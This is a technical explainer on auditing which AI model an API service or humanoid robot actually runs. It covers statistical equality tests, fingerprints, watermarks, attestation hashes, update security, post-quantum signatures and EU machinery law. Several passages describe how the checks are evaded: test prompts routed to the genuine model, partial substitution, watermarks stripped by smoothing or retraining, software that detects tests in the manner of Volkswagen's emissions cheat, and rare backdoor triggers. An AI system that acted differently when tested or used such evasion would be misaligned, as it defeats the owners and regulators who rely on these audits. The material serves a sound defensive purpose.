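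The inspector therefore has to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. A false alarm means rejecting a genuine model, and a miss means accepting a swapped one. Requiring a larger difference before rejecting a model gives fewer false alarms but more misses, and only more or better-chosen inputs can reduce both.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out a procedure for this. They gave 25 prompts to both the reference copy and the suspect model and collected an average of ten answers to each prompt. To compare two answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. They then calculated

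distance = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two suspect answers) − 2 × (average similarity of one answer from each)

If the models are the same, the distance is zero on average. To measure how much it varies by chance, the team compared the reference with itself 1,000 times. They set a threshold that only 5% of those comparisons exceeded, which fixed the false-alarm rate at 5%. The median miss rate for quantized and watermarked versions was 22.6%.

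"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, 11 services failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A failure shows that a service's outputs differ from those of Meta's weights, but not why. The provider might have compressed the model, set it up wrongly or replaced it.

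### How a provider can pass with the wrong model

Cai and colleagues tried to defeat such tests. When a compressed model gave a fifth of the answers and the genuine model gave the rest, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. For smaller models, the test detected compression less than 20% of the time even when the compressed version gave every answer. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style had earlier told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but their accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, when they had to tell a model from its compressed copy.

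Asking the model its name worked no better, because a hidden instruction usually made other models claim to be Llama. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Honest providers caused trouble too. Differences in the software that runs a model can produce a large distance even when the weights are right.

### Tests from 2026

More recent work tries to distinguish honest variation in a model's answers from a swapped model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses obscure questions with numerical answers to build a behavioural fingerprint, which is a set of answers characteristic of one model. It keeps only the questions that the reference model answers the same way each time. Wrong answers count too, because other models seldom make all the same mistakes.

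The method caught all 155 swaps that would have made commercial sense and raised no false alarms in 16 trials with the genuine model. It still made no errors when the team varied the instructions, randomness and background documents across six set-ups, while Gao and colleagues' test rejected the genuine model in 29 of 30 trials. Seven of 28 endpoints at real resellers failed the audit, and six of those seven were advertised as Claude models. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about 67 cents.

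Some earlier fingerprinting methods look less reliable under the same scrutiny. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that LLMmap can use eight questions to distinguish 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy. But Fang and colleagues found that LLMmap rejected the genuine model in 5 of 16 trials.

A provider that uses a substitute model for only some requests is still hard to catch. Fang and colleagues could detect a substitute 95% of the time only if it handled at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for such cases. The auditor uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer is, adjusts for the provider's settings, and counts the answers that are still far more surprising than the model's own would be.

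With 200 requests, the test had a false alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 services that were running the advertised model. When a substitute gave 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, it never detected the substitute, which was the previous release of the same model running on its developer's own platform.

The humanoid's planner chooses actions, so an inspector might compare its choices instead of its wording. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the kind of distance Gao and colleagues used to the tools an AI agent selects. Suppose the reference planner responds to an instruction by fetching the crate 80% of the time and asking for help 20% of the time, while the suspect planner fetches it 60% of the time and asks for help 40% of the time. The squared distance is (0.8 − 0.6)² + (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.08. This test ignores differences in wording,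 but a swapped planner that makes the same choices would pass.

All these methods need a trusted reference, and *API-TAIL* also needs the weights, which robot makers rarely share. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) instead compare a model's outputs with its own earlier ones. They look for inputs on which two candidates for the next token are almost tied, because a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. They tried the method on 131 services, and it costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable text-only methods. An owner could use it to detect changes to the planner from the day of delivery, but not to verify that the right planner was delivered.

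### How many inputs a test needs

Suppose a swapped model behaves differently from the tested one on 1% of inputs. The inspector draws inputs independently and at random, and can always recognise a difference. One test misses the swap with probability 0.99, and n tests all miss it with probability 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching it,

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The inspector needs 299 tests. Dividing 3 by the share of inputs that produce different outputs gives a good estimate of this number. The last column of the table assumes each test on a robot takes one minute.

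| Share of inputs on which the swapped model differs | Tests needed | Time on one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Half an hour |
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 5.7 years |

A robot that passes 299 tests could still be running another model, one that differs on fewer than 1% of inputs.

The calculation also assumes that a genuine model never differs from the reference. If it differs on 0.1% of inputs, an inspector who rejects the robot for a single difference in 299 tests will wrongly reject a genuine model 26% of the time. Requiring three differences in 630 tests lowers this false-alarm rate to 2.6% and keeps the miss rate just under 5%. Fang and colleagues use the same kind of calculation with noisier models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers differed from its own recorded answers 1.3% of the time, and GLM-4.7-Flash's differed 16.2%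 of the time.

Fang and colleagues later ran 28 more trials on an expanded set of genuine models, again without a false alarm. By the same shortcut, if all 44 trials were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%.

A rare trigger, like the words that activate the Binghamton team's backdoored planners, defeats this approach. The 1% is the share of the inspector's chosen inputs that produce different outputs, and that share is zero if none of those inputs contains the trigger.

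### Why a robot is harder to test

No published test appears to identify an unmarked vision-language-action (VLA) model from its behaviour alone. A VLA's outputs are continuous numbers, so two good movements almost never match exactly, and the inspector has to decide how much difference to allow. Many VLAs also begin each movement from fresh random numbers, so the same model reaches for the same crate slightly differently each time. Different VLAs may also behave very similarly when they succeed at the same task, as Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*.

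The inspector also sees the robot's movement instead of the command behind it. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) describes the difficulties: the camera and the robot run on different clocks, inertia and friction alter the effect of each command, and sensor noise mixes with the task's ordinary movements. On the humanoid, the motor-control model also changes the VLA's output.

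Trials are slow because someone has to put the crate back each time, and their starting conditions vary as the battery drains and the joints warm up. Some of the most important differences between models, such as how the robot reacts when a person steps into its path, are too dangerous to test with a real person. An inspector can use a dummy, a lower speed or a simulator instead, but the model then receives different inputs from those it would get at work.

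If the maker lets the inspector feed recorded camera images straight to the VLA, the inspector can run thousands of tests without moving the arm. But the robot's software could then recognise the test and switch to the approved model. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Hiding the tests in ordinary work is safer, using normal crates, normal shifts and a camera that the owner controls. Fang and colleagues likewise generate fresh questions that look like ordinary requests.

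### Watermarks that show in the movement

AttestLLM checks its watermark inside the device, but some other watermarks show in the robot's commands or movements.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, hide the mark in the random numbers from which the model starts a movement:

marked start = √(1 − β²) × ordinary noise + β × secret pattern

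The secret pattern looks like ordinary noise to anyone without the key. It is mixed with ordinary noise, and β, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. The mixture has the same statistics as ordinary noise, so the robot works about as well as before. To check for the mark, the maker records the motor commands, searches for the starting numbers that would have produced them, and compares those numbers with the secret pattern.

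The team tested a VLA and a related type of model on two benchmarks each. Using 16 recorded runs, they detected the mark every time. They had set the false-alarm rate at 1%, but the actual rate was 2.4% in one of the four model-benchmark pairs. Heavy smoothing or added jitter could hide the mark in the VLA without spoiling its work, and detection then stayed below 20% even with 64 runs. Training a new model to imitate the marked one removed the mark completely.

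Amir and colleagues need only watch a robot move to check its model. They first put a secret pattern into the small random variations in its movement, within a chosen band of frequencies. They detected the pattern on a real wheeled robot from 50-second motion-capture recordings. They also detected it from ordinary video, but only in simulation. The method needs a clear view of the robot and a control model that acts partly at random, and they didn't test it on a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

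To check for Sun and colleagues' watermark, the verifier has to replace two internal parts of the vision-language-action (VLA) model, so it isn't an outside test in the same sense. Their detector was at least 99.7% confident that marked models carried the watermark, and at most 0.6% confident that unmarked ones did. Its confidence was still 100% after 4-bit quantization, although the robot's success rate fell from 96.8% to 86.4%.

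Liu and colleagues' mark also survived fine-tuning in all four combinations. This durability helps a maker find stolen copies but is a drawback for a buyer. A warehouse owner who found either mark would learn that the VLA came from the right family, but not whether it was the version the laboratory had tested. A regulator who suspects the maker would learn even less, because the maker holds the key and can put the same mark in an untested model.

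### What each kind of check can catch

The table compares outside testing with a hash of the weights in a signed report. The comparison assumes that the inspector has a good reference copy and that the hash came from an independent laboratory.

| What is wrong | Outside testing | Hash of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A different model that often acts differently | Probably detects it, after enough trials | Detects it |
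| A different version that acts almost the same | Probably misses it | Detects it |
| A rare trigger added after approval | Almost certainly misses it | Detects it if the robot measures the weights after the change |
| A rare trigger already in the approved model | Almost certainly misses it | Misses it |
| Correct weights with the wrong camera settings | May detect it | Misses it |
| Correct weights in memory while a person steers the robot | May detect it | Misses it |
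| A report forged with a stolen key | May detect the swapped model | Misses it |

Online services have already had faults that a hash of the weights could miss. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model, and they went unnoticed for weeks. The same year, changes to the system prompt of xAI's Grok caused three incidents.

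Cai and colleagues consider TEEs the most robust defense against a provider that swaps models through software. On their test server, a TEE reduced total output by less than 3% with 64 requests running at once. They published this in April 2025, before TEE.fail showed that a server's operator could forge a TEE's evidence. Outside testing doesn't depend on the operator's hardware, so it gives the planner's users some protection against that kind of fraud.

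To test the VLA, the owner of a fleet could have many robots do the same task and look for one that moves differently. The difference could just as easily come from a worn joint as from a swapped model, so the test only identifies which robot to open up and inspect. If the maker has put the same wrong model in every robot, none will stand out.

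## Keeping the check valid through updates, outages and key changes

A warehouse robot may work for ten years. In that time its maker will release new models, its network will sometimes fail, and mathematicians may find weaknesses in the signature scheme that its start-up code relies on. Updates also give attackers a way to compromise the robot. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target update channels, along with the credentials and cloud services that control robots.

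### One update, forty robots

Suppose the maker improves the VLA, and the owner's 40 humanoids have to move from version 7 to version 8. The old compiled file has the hash 9b07, and the new one has the hash 51fa.

| Day | What happens | VLA hashes the owner's server accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The laboratory tests version 8 and signs its hash, and the maker signs a new manifest | 9b07 |
| 2 | The owner adds the new hash to the reference list | 9b07 and 51fa |
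| 3 | Two robots install version 8 and work in a closed aisle | 9b07 and 51fa |
| 6 to 10 | The other 38 robots install it, a few each night | 9b07 and 51fa |
| 11 | The owner marks version 7 as outdated | 51fa, and 9b07 with a warning |
| 30 | The owner removes version 7 from the list | 51fa |

If the robots installed version 8 before the owner updated the list, they would fail their next check even though they were running the right model. Each robot keeps the old file until the new one has started properly, which takes another 6 GB of storage. If the robots running version 8 start dropping crates on day 4, only two robots have to return to the old version.

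While both hashes are valid, an intruder could return a robot to version 7 and the robot would still pass the check. The server can prevent this by recording which version each robot should have, so that robot 12 fails if it reports version 7 after its own update. A robot that comes back from repair after three months will also fail, and should get the update before it gets any work.

### Stopping a return to an old version

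A signature on an old release stays valid, so a signature check alone can't stop a rollback. An attacker can roll a device back to restore a flaw the maker has fixed, and an owner might do so to regain root access.

One defence is a hardware version counter that can only go up. The start-up code refuses to run any software with a lower version number. Some chips count by burning a fuse at each step. With monthly releases, a chip with 32 such fuses would run out in less than three years, so a maker might raise the counter only when an old version has a security flaw. A TPM can count much higher, but it only helps if trustworthy software reads the counter. A boot counter may cover only the bootloader, in which case the maker has to add a version check for the weights.

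The counter can also stop an honest maker from rolling back a bad update. If the counter goes up on day 3 and the two test robots then start dropping crates on version 8, they can't return to version 7. The maker can either wait to raise the counter until the whole fleet has run the new version for a while, or sign the old weights again as version 9.

The Update Framework (TUF) is a published design for updates that stay safe even if an attacker controls the download server. It divides the signing among four roles:

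- The root role lists the keys that the other roles may use. Its holders keep their own keys offline.
- The targets role lists the approved files and their hashes.
- The snapshot role gives the current version of each list, so an attacker can't combine lists from different releases.
- The timestamp role signs a short-lived statement of the latest snapshot. If no new statement arrives, the robot can tell that someone may be withholding updates.

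The robot remembers the version numbers it has seen and rejects lower ones. To change the root keys, the key holders sign the new list with both the old and new keys, so a robot that has been switched off for a year can follow the changes one at a time.

Uptane adapts TUF to cars, which contain many small computers. One repository holds all the approved software, and its most important keys stay offline. A second, called the director, selects which of the approved files each car should install, so someone who breaks into it can't add their own. The car also sends back a signed list of what each computer has installed. This design would suit the humanoid, with its safety controller and motor drives, but a dishonest maker that holds all the keys could still approve any software.

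The IETF has also worked on updates for small devices. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021) describes the general design, including devices with two processors. *CBOR-based SUIT Manifest* (IETF, 2026) defines a manifest that works much like a short script. Its "conditions" check something without changing it, such as whether a file is correct and meant for this device, and its "directives" carry out actions such as copying or unpacking the file. A sequence number lets the device reject an older manifest. The format was still a draft in June 2026.

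### Robots that learn on the job

Some robots may change their weights without a software release. The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), already describes machines that can learn new actions and become more autonomous. If each of the 40 humanoids fine-tuned its VLA every night, the fleet would produce 280 new hashes a week, and none would match the laboratory's.

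The maker can avoid this by collecting recordings from the robots, training one new model centrally and releasing it as an ordinary update. That is the easiest arrangement to verify, but the robots learn weeks late and the recordings leave the warehouse.

Alternatively, the maker can freeze the VLA and let each robot train only a small adapter. The server can still compare the large file with the laboratory's hash and handle the adapter separately. But even a small adapter can be harmful, as the Binghamton team's backdoored soft prompts showed.

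A robot could also sign a provenance record for each night's training, though Thor's graphics processor has no TEE to protect the training run. Even with an accurate record, the robot would need to pass a fixed set of tests before using what it had learned, and its safety controller should not learn at all. Under the machinery law, the risk assessment should cover the software updates the maker foresees and the ways the maker intends the machine's behaviour to evolve, so a maker can't leave learning entirely to the owner.

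### When the check fails or the network is down

Suppose a humanoid robot is carrying a crate when its report fails. A security engineer would want to stop the suspect software at once, but a safety engineer would object that the robot needs its motor-control model to stay upright and would fall with the crate. An industrial arm can usually lock its brakes and hold still, but a standing humanoid has to keep balancing.

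The machinery law, which applies from January 2027, supports both engineers. It calls for proportionate measures against malicious third parties who could make a machine unsafe. It also requires that a lost or faulty connection not lead to a hazardous situation when a machine is controlled wirelessly. A humanoid that cut its motors whenever it lost contact with the server could break that rule by falling on someone, but it could also be dangerous to let it run indefinitely with unverified weights.

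The best time for a robot to refuse to run is before it stands up, when a failed check means only lost working time. If the check fails while the robot is moving, a small program should make it put down its load, sit, and then cut the power. The maker should have tested and measured this program separately from the VLA. If the motor-control model has failed the check, the robot must either keep using it for a few more seconds or fall over.

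A wrong hash is evidence that something has changed. A missing reply from the server is more often due to a broken router, although an intruder can cause it deliberately. The owner can set a different response for each case.

| Response | Where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop, after sitting down | Unknown weights, or an expired pass | False alarms halt work, and if silence alone triggers a stop, anyone who can jam the network can stop the fleet |
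| Reduced speed | Outdated firmware, or an outage while people are nearby | The safety controller has to enforce the limit, because a suspect model could ignore it |
| Time-limited pass | An outage after a good check | A change made since the last check stays hidden until the pass expires |

Halving the robot's speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter, but a crate it drops lands just as hard. If the server checks 40 robots every hour of a 16-hour day and one check in a thousand fails by mistake, a strict stopping rule will halt a healthy robot about every day and a half. If managers see that often enough, they may switch the check off. For this warehouse, a pass lasting one shift, with reduced speed near people during an outage, seems a reasonable compromise, though a wrong weights hash should still stop the robot completely.

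### Revoking a robot, a batch or an authority

If someone extracts robot 12's key, the owner deletes it from the server's list and the server rejects the robot's next report. A door controller with no connection will keep accepting the robot's pass until it expires, which is another reason to make passes expire quickly.

A leaked factory secret or a flaw in one batch of chips is much worse. The maker has to revoke every affected robot, even though most of them won't have been tampered with, because they can no longer be verified. Some chips can't be repaired. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) describes a 2024 flaw in Infineon technology used in YubiKeys, small devices for logging in securely. Nobody can update a YubiKey's firmware, so a hardware-level fix meant replacing the device. For a robot, the equivalent might be replacing the TPM or computing module.

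A certificate authority can also lose control of its key. In October 2026, news broke that someone had compromised an intermediate authority at the company eMudhra. Garrett (2026) explains in *What do we do with keys?* that such a key lets its holder sign certificates for any website. In *Your MCU Likely Escaped the eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, Mangum (2026) noticed a burst of software updates but thought that devices built on small microcontrollers were probably unaffected. A robot that did trust a compromised authority would keep trusting it until an update removed that authority.

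The keys in the robot's fuses are the hardest to change. Thor's 16 key slots give the maker spares, but the boot code is fixed, so no update can make it check a kind of signature that the chip's designers didn't build in.

### Which signatures the 2026 warnings concern

Two pieces of news in late 2026 made that limit more urgent. Soghoian (2026) warns in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people are confusing the two.

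On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, the mathematical objects behind several new standards meant to resist quantum computers. The signature schemes among those standards are ML-DSA and FN-DSA, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). The algorithm breaks neither, because it has an advantage only on lattices far larger than the ones they use. CIRG, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack needs vastly more computation against today's standards than older attacks that are already infeasible, but it expects the attack to improve. On 3 December, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to move to them faster.

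On 2 December, the NSA (2026), the US agency responsible for protecting classified systems, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some widely used cryptographic systems. It didn't name the algorithms. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged a switch "as soon as possible" in a statement quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

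The NSA's advice includes a list of algorithms to look for. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves, which the common P-256 and Ed25519 signatures use, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency already preferred larger keys and might have written the same list without a new attack. Later reports favour Valsorda's reading. Petersson notes that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Petersson also relays a second-hand claim that P-256 is broken, which the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source.

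| Signature | What the news means for it | Sensible use in a robot |
|---|---|---|
| P-256 and Ed25519 | Probably weakened, though no official has confirmed it | Replace, starting with the maker's keys |
| RSA-2048 | Not on the NSA's list of examples | Older equipment only |
| RSA-3072 and P-384 | The NSA still accepts them for root keys | A stopgap, since a large quantum computer would break both |
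| ML-DSA and FN-DSA | The lattice attack concerns them but isn't practical | ML-DSA for new designs, at the highest security level the device can support |
| LMS, XMSS and SLH-DSA | They rest on hash functions, so neither lattices nor elliptic curves matter | Boot code and firmware, if the chip supports them |

The last group is harder to use. An LMS or XMSS signer must never use the same one-time key twice, and an SLH-DSA signature is at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. That size is negligible next to a 6 GB model, but a motor controller may have only tens of kilobytes of memory.

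Verification depends mainly on signatures, the slowest part of the switch to post-quantum cryptography. A study by the research organisation MITRE found products with post-quantum key exchange already shipping while signatures lagged, according to Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*. Garrett points out that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256, and estimates that physically extracting a key from a TPM costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. The cost of breaking P-256 isn't publicly known, but if it is higher than the cost of extraction, a weak key in a TPM is still safer than a strong one on a disk.

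Garrett's reasoning applies to a single robot's key but not to the maker's signing key. An attacker who forged the maker's signature could send a false update to the whole fleet, so they would have reason to spend far more on it, and they could work from the public key without touching a robot. Makers should therefore replace their own signing keys first, and each robot must also stop accepting the old kind of signature. Valsorda warns that authentication is secure only after the last vulnerable root key is gone.

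A robot bought now could easily still be working in 2036. The NSA warns that owners who don't buy quantum-resistant boot protection may have to replace hardware later, and advises leaving spare memory and processing power for new algorithms. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) calls the ability to change algorithms while systems keep running "crypto agility". The quantum-resistant updates for Infineon's TPM cover only the chip's own firmware, so they don't protect the robot's boot signatures.

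Burning the newest signature scheme into hardware is risky too. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes how, in July, a Claude model took a few hours on one server to recover keys that could forge signatures in HAWK-256. This was a test-size version of a scheme that NIST was still considering, and no deployed product used it.

Old reports also need protection. In 2034, an insurer may rely on a report that a robot signed in 2026, and by then that kind of signature may be easy to forge. If the insurer put the report's hash in a transparency log in 2026, and independent parties kept copies of the log's root, the insurer could still show that the report existed before the forgery became possible.

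### The owner's side of the lock

If a robot runs only software signed by its maker, its owner can't install their own, even to get a slower, more cautious VLA. If the maker goes out of business, nobody can sign a repair. If the VLA needs a decryption key from the maker's server at every start, the robot can't start when the server is down. If a technician fits a motor drive from a scrapped robot, the measurements may no longer match. Researchers such as Laflamme need deep access to find flaws, and a lock that keeps out criminals keeps them out too.

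Manufacturers could let owners add their own keys, as many PCs already do for UEFI Secure Boot. Google's Pixel phones can accept an owner's key, show a warning at start-up, and report in their attestation that the system was verified with the owner's key. A robot could do the same, and require someone to press a switch inside the case so that an intruder on the network couldn't add a key. The attestation would still show the insurer what was running.

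Another reply is to have attestation report what is running without blocking it. The owner can run anything, and the insurer or the dispatch system can act on the report. This gives little protection to the lorry driver at the loading bay, who never sees the report. It may not give the owner much freedom either, if the insurer and the maker's cloud service both reject modified robots.

A maker could instead lock only the safety controller, which limits force and speed, and leave the VLA unlocked. The controller's program is small and seldom changes, so the lock would rarely interfere with repair or research. But an unsafe VLA could still stack a crate where it will fall on someone, without exceeding any speed limit.

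Under the EU's machinery law, a "substantial modification" is a physical or digital change that the maker didn't foresee and that adds enough risk to require significant new protective measures. Repairs that leave a machine compliant don't count. Whoever makes a substantial modification has to assess the machine again before putting it into service. An owner who installs a different VLA may therefore take on a duty that used to be the maker's, and will need working measurements to show exactly what changed. The robot can keep producing those measurements with an owner's key, but they may be lost if the owner has to break the maker's lock.

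## What laws require a machine to reveal about its software

The warehouse owner and the insurer can ask for hashes and signed reports in a contract, but a maker can refuse to supply them unless a law requires it to. Several laws now require a machine or its maker to reveal something about the software. They differ on whether the machine itself must identify its software, whether weights count as software, whether changes must be recorded, who may see the information, and whether anyone can verify it cryptographically.

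### The EU Machinery Regulation

The rules that fit the humanoid best are in Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which lists health and safety requirements for machines. Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", requires a machine to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely and to keep that information easily accessible at all times. The section doesn't restrict who may read the information, so the owner could check it on the robot's screen before each shift.

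The section also does not define what counts as identifying software. A maker could display "version 7.2", show a hash, or have the robot send a signed report in the IETF's format. Any of these would seem to comply, and displaying the version number is the easiest.

The law is less clear about whether makers must identify weights. They must protect the "software and data" that are critical for the machine's compliance, and a file of weights fits that description well. But the duty to identify mentions only software, so a maker could name the inference program and leave out the weights it loads. A maker could also argue that only the safety controller's program is necessary for safe operation, because the controller can stop the robot whatever the models output.

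That argument is weak for the motor-control model, since a humanoid that loses its balance can fall on someone. It is also doubtful for the VLA, whose output determines how the robot grips a crate. Under section 1.2.1, on control systems, nothing a machine is holding may fall or be ejected. But the planner runs in a data centre, so it isn't "installed on" the robot and the duty to identify software doesn't apply to it.

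The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the software or its configuration. Section 1.2.1 also requires a log of interventions and of the safety-software versions uploaded after the machine went on sale, covering five years from each upload. If the maker last updates the safety controller in June 2027, the entry for that update can be deleted in June 2032, even if the machine is still running that version.

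The log exists only to show that the machine complies when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This clause gives an insurer investigating an accident no right to the log, so the insurer would need a contract or a court order.

Neither section requires cryptographic proof. Critical software must have "adequate" protection against corruption, and the maker chooses the method. An intruder with root access who replaced the VLA could therefore also edit the log, unless the maker had protected the log separately.

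### The date, and the attempt to move it

As first published, the regulation was to apply from 14 January 2027. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) changed this to 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, explains in *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that the original dates were miscalculated. The July 2026 amendment did not change the new date, and a Northern Ireland Assembly document about that amendment still gives 20 January.

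Manufacturers had tried to postpone the software requirements. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, four associations wanted sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 delayed until 11 December 2027, when most of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, starts to apply. They estimated that compliance would cost more than €1 million for each platform architecture, and as much as €5 million extra for some manufacturers. They also complained that the standards would arrive too late. The European Trade Union Confederation replied that the dangers of remote access were not new, and that companies that had put off the work so far would not do it if given more time.

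The manufacturers were right about the standards, but their argument that the two laws duplicate each other is weaker. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require a machine to display which safety software it is running, so delaying the other law would have postponed that duty with nothing to replace it. In April the European Commission foresaw no delay, according to the minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

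The new rules apply to each robot that reaches the EU market from 20 January 2027, even if the design is older. If the warehouse received 30 of its humanoids in 2026 and gets the other ten in February 2027, only those ten have to identify their software. A certificate issued under the old machinery directive stays valid until it expires, but the European Commission expects makers to show separately that newly sold machines meet the new security and AI requirements.

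### EN 50742, the standard behind the rule

EN 50742 is a draft European standard that turns sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 into engineering requirements. *Safety of machinery* (2026), from its German publisher VDE, describes it as covering both accidental and malicious corruption that could create a hazard. The European standards bodies aimed to publish it in October 2026, according to the European Commission's April minutes. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reports that it was still in its final vote on 5 October.

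Following a published harmonised standard gives a maker a legal presumption of compliance only after the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, makers have to show for themselves that their machines comply, and for some categories of high-risk machine they need an outside assessor, called a notified body.

Under the standard, a maker first lists the software, data and interfaces that affect safety. The maker then estimates how capable an attacker would have to be and how exposed the machine is. Each safety function gets a level from SRSL0, for completely isolated networks, to SRSL3, where an attack is highly probable. A humanoid with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and a planner in the cloud could hardly qualify for SRSL0. Because the list includes data as well as software, weights belong on it if changing them could make the robot unsafe.

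The measures IBF describes include secure boot, signed updates and switching to a safe state when the safety system's data fails an integrity check. To do that, the humanoid would sit down before cutting the power. Logs must be readable, and a maker that uses a binary format must document it well enough for someone else to write a converter. Where digital records aren't reasonably possible, a broken seal can serve as evidence.

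These requirements are useful to an investigator, but a readable log can still be false. Syslog, one of the log formats the standard lists, has no signatures in its basic form. Secure boot doesn't help a regulator who suspects the maker. None of the measures IBF lists would give an outside party a signed report to check.

The Commission has also started publishing a non-binding guide to the regulation. The expert group approved the guide's chapter on corruption and control systems on 5 November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. In October, the editors of the Commission's guide had not yet agreed on the part about AI-supported safety functions, so makers will probably start applying the law without official advice on when a learned model counts as such a function.

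### How the AI Act reaches a robot

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans some practices and sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the rules in place until July 2026, a machine with such a system would have had to meet both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) ended most of that overlap. Only a few of the AI Act's articles now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

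The additions must reflect specified parts of the AI Act, including Articles 12, 15 and 19. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, and Article 19 requires the provider to keep those logs for at least six months. Article 15 concerns weights, since it calls for measures against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained models. None of these articles requires a machine to report a hash of its weights, and the Commission hasn't yet settled the wording for machinery.

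The humanoid may not be high-risk. It would qualify only if its AI system is a safety component, or is itself the machine, and the machine is of a kind that requires outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires that assessment for machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Industry groups complained that the meaning of this phrase was unsettled. It might cover any model trained by machine learning, or only one that keeps learning after delivery. The second reading would cover a frozen VLA only if the maker lets it train again.

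The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component by specifying that a system intended only for automation, convenience or better performance has no safety function. That would seem to exclude a VLA that moves crates. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people, so the maker could argue that the VLA is excluded and the regulator could argue that it is covered. Learned human detection, such as Agility plans for Digit, is an easier case because its purpose is to prevent injuries.

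The planner may also fall under rules for general-purpose models, which since August 2025 have required providers to give documentation to companies that build on their models. This documentation describes the model but doesn't show which copy a server was running at a given time.

### Cars: a number that anyone can read

UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates in cars, lorries and some other vehicles. It is the most developed example of a law that requires a machine to identify its software, though it doesn't apply to warehouse robots.

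An authority must approve each type of vehicle under UN regulations on matters such as steering and braking before the manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer can give the software relevant to each regulation an identifier called an RXSWIN, where X is the regulation's number. Steering software, for example, is approved under Regulation 79 and has an R79SWIN. An inspector reads the identifier through the diagnostic port that garages use. A manufacturer that doesn't store these identifiers on the vehicle must make the software versions readable through the same port and declare to the authority which approvals they belong to.

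The manufacturer also keeps a register of the software each RXSWIN covers, before and after every update. The register includes "integrity validation data", such as checksums or hashes, which can be used to detect changes to a file. An approval authority can inspect the register. The car only has to supply the RXSWIN, so a roadside inspector gets that identifier but not the hashes, which are kept in the manufacturer's records.

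An RXSWIN is a declaration. Someone chose the number and stored it in the car, and reading it back doesn't involve examining the software. A hash, in contrast, is a measurement, because a program computes it from the file. The difference would show up on the humanoid if it used version numbers in the same way:

| What happened | Version the robot reports | Hash of its VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2 | 9b07 |
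| Someone replaced the weights and left the label alone | 7.2 | e6d2 |
| Someone changed only the label | 7.3 | 9b07 |

Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect the RXSWIN against unauthorised changes. This addresses the case in the third row but not the second, where the RXSWIN is intact and the weights are wrong. For that case, the regulation requires manufacturers to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates, and to have a process for checking that the software on a component matches its RXSWIN. Both requirements depend on the manufacturer doing the work honestly.

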